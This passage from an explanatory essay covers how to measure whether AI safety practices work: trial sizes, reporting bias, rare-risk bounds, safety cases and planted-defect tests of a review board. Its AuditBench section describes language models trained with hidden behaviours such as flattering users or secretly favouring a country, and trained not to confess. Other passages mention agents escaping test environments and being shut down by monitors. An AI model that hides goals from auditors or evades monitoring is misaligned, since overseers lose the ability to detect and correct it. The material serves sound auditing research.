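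To detect a fall from 10 to 5 incidents per million sessions, the company needs 7.85 × 15 / 25, or about 4.7 million sessions in each group. If both rates are a tenth as high, it needs about 47 million. Either way, it should expect about 47 incidents without the practice and 24 with it, because the trial's power depends on the number of incidents. Bosomprah makes this point with a vaccine trial of 6,000 children. If only about 20 children in the control group would catch malaria, the trial is effectively small, because the children who stay healthy add almost no information about the vaccine.

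Smaller effects take many more sessions to detect. Detecting a fall from 10 to 7.5 incidents per million sessions, the 25% reduction the company set as its threshold, takes 22 million sessions in each group. Detecting a fall from 10 to 9, similar to the effect of workplace inspections, takes about 149 million. The company could observe more incidents in fewer sessions by studying only agents with access to thousands of files, but the result might not apply to ordinary users.

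Assigning whole customers instead of single sessions also raises the number. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the number of customers needed in each group, a formula that can be written here as

c = 1 + 7.85 × [(a + b)/y + k²(a² + b²)] / (a − b)²

where y is the number of sessions per customer and k measures how much customers differ, as the standard deviation of their incident rates divided by the average. If each customer has a million sessions and k is 0.5, detecting the fall from 10 to 5 takes 16 customers in each group, with 16 million sessions between them. Even if every customer had unlimited sessions, the company would still need 11 in each group.

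A removal trial needs even more data if it is to avoid missing a moderate rise in injuries, as the Woolworths trial could have. If a form has no effect and the incident rate is 10 per million, ruling out a rise to 12 takes about 39 million sessions in each group. That is more than eight times as many as it takes to detect a fall from 10 to 5. A company with less data can still drop a form, but it should say how large an increase it could have missed.

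### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

The sample-size calculation also implies that, if the prompt works, the group without it will suffer about 24 more incidents than it would have with it. This number stays the same when incidents are rarer, because the trial has to run for longer. Losing 24 files may be acceptable to find out whether everyone should get the prompt, but 24 deaths would not be.

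Withholding a safeguard from some users in a trial is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it works, the harm is minor or reversible, and the company couldn't have given it to everyone at once. Users who bear the risk should know about the trial. Developers shouldn't test a filter on weapon-making instructions by switching it off for half of a chatbot's users, but they can test it with red-teamers or compare two versions so that every user has some protection.

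Someone other than the team that built the safeguard should watch the results and be able to stop the trial early. The stopping rule has to exist before the trial begins, because checking the data every week and stopping at the first good result raises the rate of false successes far above one in 20. Bosomprah adds that a trial that is too large can be unethical, because some people go without a useful treatment after the question has been answered.

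Giving an untested safeguard to everyone isn't necessarily cautious, because it may do nothing or have harmful side effects, and without a comparison nobody will find out.

### When reports change but harm does not

Incident counts depend on both how often harm happens and how often people report it. In the example below, one practice halves the harm but also teaches users to report it, while another leaves the harm unchanged and discourages reports.

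| | True incidents per million sessions | Share reported | Reported incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Effective practice that encourages reporting | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Useless practice that discourages reporting | 10 | 20% | 2 |

A manager who relied on the reports would keep the useless practice and drop the effective one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies this problem in AI data, where companies that invest more in detection find more violations. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020), Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad say that a common misuse of data in safety research is to treat reported events as a measure of actual events.

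One remedy is to count harm through a channel the practice doesn't affect, as the California inspection study did with compensation claims. Another is to measure the reporting rate. A company could stage 30 harmless incidents, send them through the normal complaints process and count how many reach the log. If 12 do, the reporting rate is about 40%. The company can repeat the exercise in both groups.

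Public databases have further gaps because they rely mostly on news stories. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources favor sudden and alarming events. Slower harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report. Recent months can also look safer than they were because some reports arrive months after the event. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes estimating the missing reports from past delays and using Google search trends to account for bursts of public attention. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect much fuller data on their own systems, so they can avoid some of these problems.

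A count also needs a measure of exposure, meaning the number of chances for the harm to occur. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when users in the United States sought support.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
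| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Harmful responses rose by about two-thirds, or 1.6 million, but the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that safeguards were getting worse, while looking only at the risk per conversation would hide the additional harmful responses. News reports were a poor guide to either measure. In one incident database, the count rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, almost entirely because two entries each covered many cases.

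These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots and had to guess the figures for some earlier months. Their model gave only a 59% chance that exposure had risen while the risk per conversation fell. They declined to classify the trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks go unreported. A falling rate also cannot show which safeguard caused the fall, because companies changed their models, filters and rules in the same period.

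### What planted faults can measure

When real faults are rare, a company can plant some and count how many its reviewers find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this for alignment audits in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

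The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary chat. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. With the same tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained with documents describing the behavior, but the tool added little on models trained with examples of it. An auditor who tested the tool only on the first kind of model would be far too confident in it.

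Some tools also produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored or misunderstood. A company therefore has to test the whole audit, including the people or programs that interpret the results, and not just the tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, so they could make adjustments without looking at the other 44. However, the reported results seem to include those 12, so the tools' scores may be slightly too high. As the earlier pass-rate calculation showed for models, a test is most informative when nobody has used it to make improvements. Every model in the benchmark also had something wrong with it, so the results don't show how often the investigator would flag a sound model. A company that runs its own test should include cases with no faults, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would seem to perform well.

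### Risks too rare to count

The 95% upper limit of 3/n, given earlier for clean test results, applies to any record without incidents. If the chance of an event in each independent trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths in a series of operations. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 1%, but not one of 0.5%.

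The limit also depends on how well someone looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. If a monitor detects only half of the escapes from a test environment, recording no escapes puts the limit at 6/n instead of 3/n.

The upper limit isn't a best estimate. One safeguard might have no failures in 300 tests and another none in 3,000, giving upper limits of 1% and 0.1%. A manager who treated these as estimates would think the first safeguard was ten times as risky, when the only known difference is that it has been tested less. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious figures can lead to bad decisions later, and recommends combining the data with other knowledge. For catastrophic AI risk, experts disagree so much about what that other knowledge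 is that combining it with the data may not settle the argument.

If ten companies developed leading models for five years and none caused a catastrophe, that would be 50 company-years, and the upper limit on each company's annual risk would be about 6%. The record would still be compatible with a 5% annual risk at every company, which few people would accept. A trial would be even less practical. Detecting a fall from one catastrophe in 1,000 company-years to one in 2,000 would take about 47,000 company-years in each group. With five companies per group, the trial would last more than 9,000 years and include about 70 catastrophes.

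Researchers can still test each link in the causal chain, which Rae and colleagues recommend when nobody can reliably measure the likelihood of an accident. A developer that relies on shutting down a misbehaving agent can rehearse the sequence, recording whether the monitor raises an alert, how soon a person reads it and how long the shutdown takes. In OpenAI's September incident, stopping the job took far longer than raising the alert, so a better monitor would have helped little. If four links each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works about 66% of the time. But links may also fail together, such as when a power cut disables both the monitor and the shutdown system.

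Near misses provide more data than disasters. A near miss can show which barriers failed and which one held. But a company might have eliminated only the easy cases, so fewer near misses don't guarantee a lower risk of catastrophe, just as fewer minor injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cautions that collecting incidents doesn't reduce risk by itself, and finds that analysis of their causes is still at an early stage in AI.

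A safety case can bring this evidence together and show which assumptions no test covers. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind most evaluations of existing models: that evaluators have considered every important way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one, and that evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify such assumptions, outside experts to review them, and regulators to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They also think several of the assumptions can't currently be justified for models that act on their own, so a strict version of their rule could stop frontier development. A developer might prefer to publish the weak assumptions and continue, which would at least let outsiders see which ones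 to challenge.

Safety cases need testing too. Rae and colleagues found almost no research on whether safety cases make systems safer, although industries such as aviation and nuclear power have relied on them for decades. A regulator could insert a false assumption into a copy of a safety case and count how many outside reviewers notice it.

### Testing a pre-release review board

Some AI developers have internal panels that review new systems. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. A company can at least check whether its own panel catches problems. The figures in this example are invented.

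The company releases 60 updates a year to a customer-service agent and wants to prevent the agent from revealing one customer's data to another. The board is supposed to notice signs of a defect in the test results and order a change, which the engineers then make. The baseline is the company's automated checks alone. Before the test, the company decides to drop the board if it prevents fewer than one in ten planted defects, and to repair it if it prevents fewer than one in three.

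Over a year, a separate team gives the board 40 proposed updates with defects that the automated checks missed, mixed with 40 sound ones. The team bases the defects on past incidents, so that they aren't easier to spot than real ones, and makes sure none of these updates can reach customers. Board members know that such tests happen but not when.

| Stage | Planted defects | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
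| Reached the board | 40 | 100% |
| Board noticed the defect | 18 | 45% |
| Board ordered a change | 12 | 30% |
| Change removed the defect | 9 | 22.5% |

The board also delays 6 of the 40 sound updates. Because the test used so few planted defects, the true share of defects the board prevents could be from about 12% to 38%. At that rate, the board is worth keeping but probably needs fixing.

It would not be unusual for a reviewer to notice fewer than half of the defects. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers at a medical journal three papers, each with nine major errors inserted. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, a network that summarizes medical evidence, likewise concluded that training may improve error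 detection slightly. In the 2008 study, reviewers who didn't reject a paper had found fewer errors than those who did, so an approval may partly reflect what the reviewer missed.

To work out the cost of preventing a defect, the company assumes that 6 of its 60 real updates each year contain a serious defect that the automated checks miss. The board would prevent 22.5% of these, or about 1.35 a year. Its eight members would each spend five hours on every update at $150 an hour, which comes to $360,000 a year. The board would also delay about eight sound updates a year, at $20,000 each. The total is about $522,000 a year, or $390,000 for each defect prevented. The board is worth keeping if the average defect does more damage than that, counting customers' losses as well as the company's.

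The cheapest fix is to require the board to order a change for every serious defect it notices, since it noticed six and let them through. With this rule, and if the engineers' success rate stayed the same, the board would prevent about two defects a year at $260,000 each. The largest loss came from the 22 defects the board never noticed. More training seems unlikely to fix that, so the company could give the board raw test results and someone who can question the agent directly. The company should then repeat the test with new defects, since members may remember the old ones.

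Counting how often the board changes real updates is also useful, but harder to interpret. A board that approves all 60 may have seen 60 good updates or missed six bad ones. Planting defects doesn't measure whether engineers work more carefully because they expect a review. In principle, the company could find out by sending a random half of its updates to the board and counting defects in both halves after release. But detecting a fall in the defect rate from 10% to 7.75%, the effect estimated here, would take about 2,500 updates in each group, or more than 80 years at 60 updates a year.
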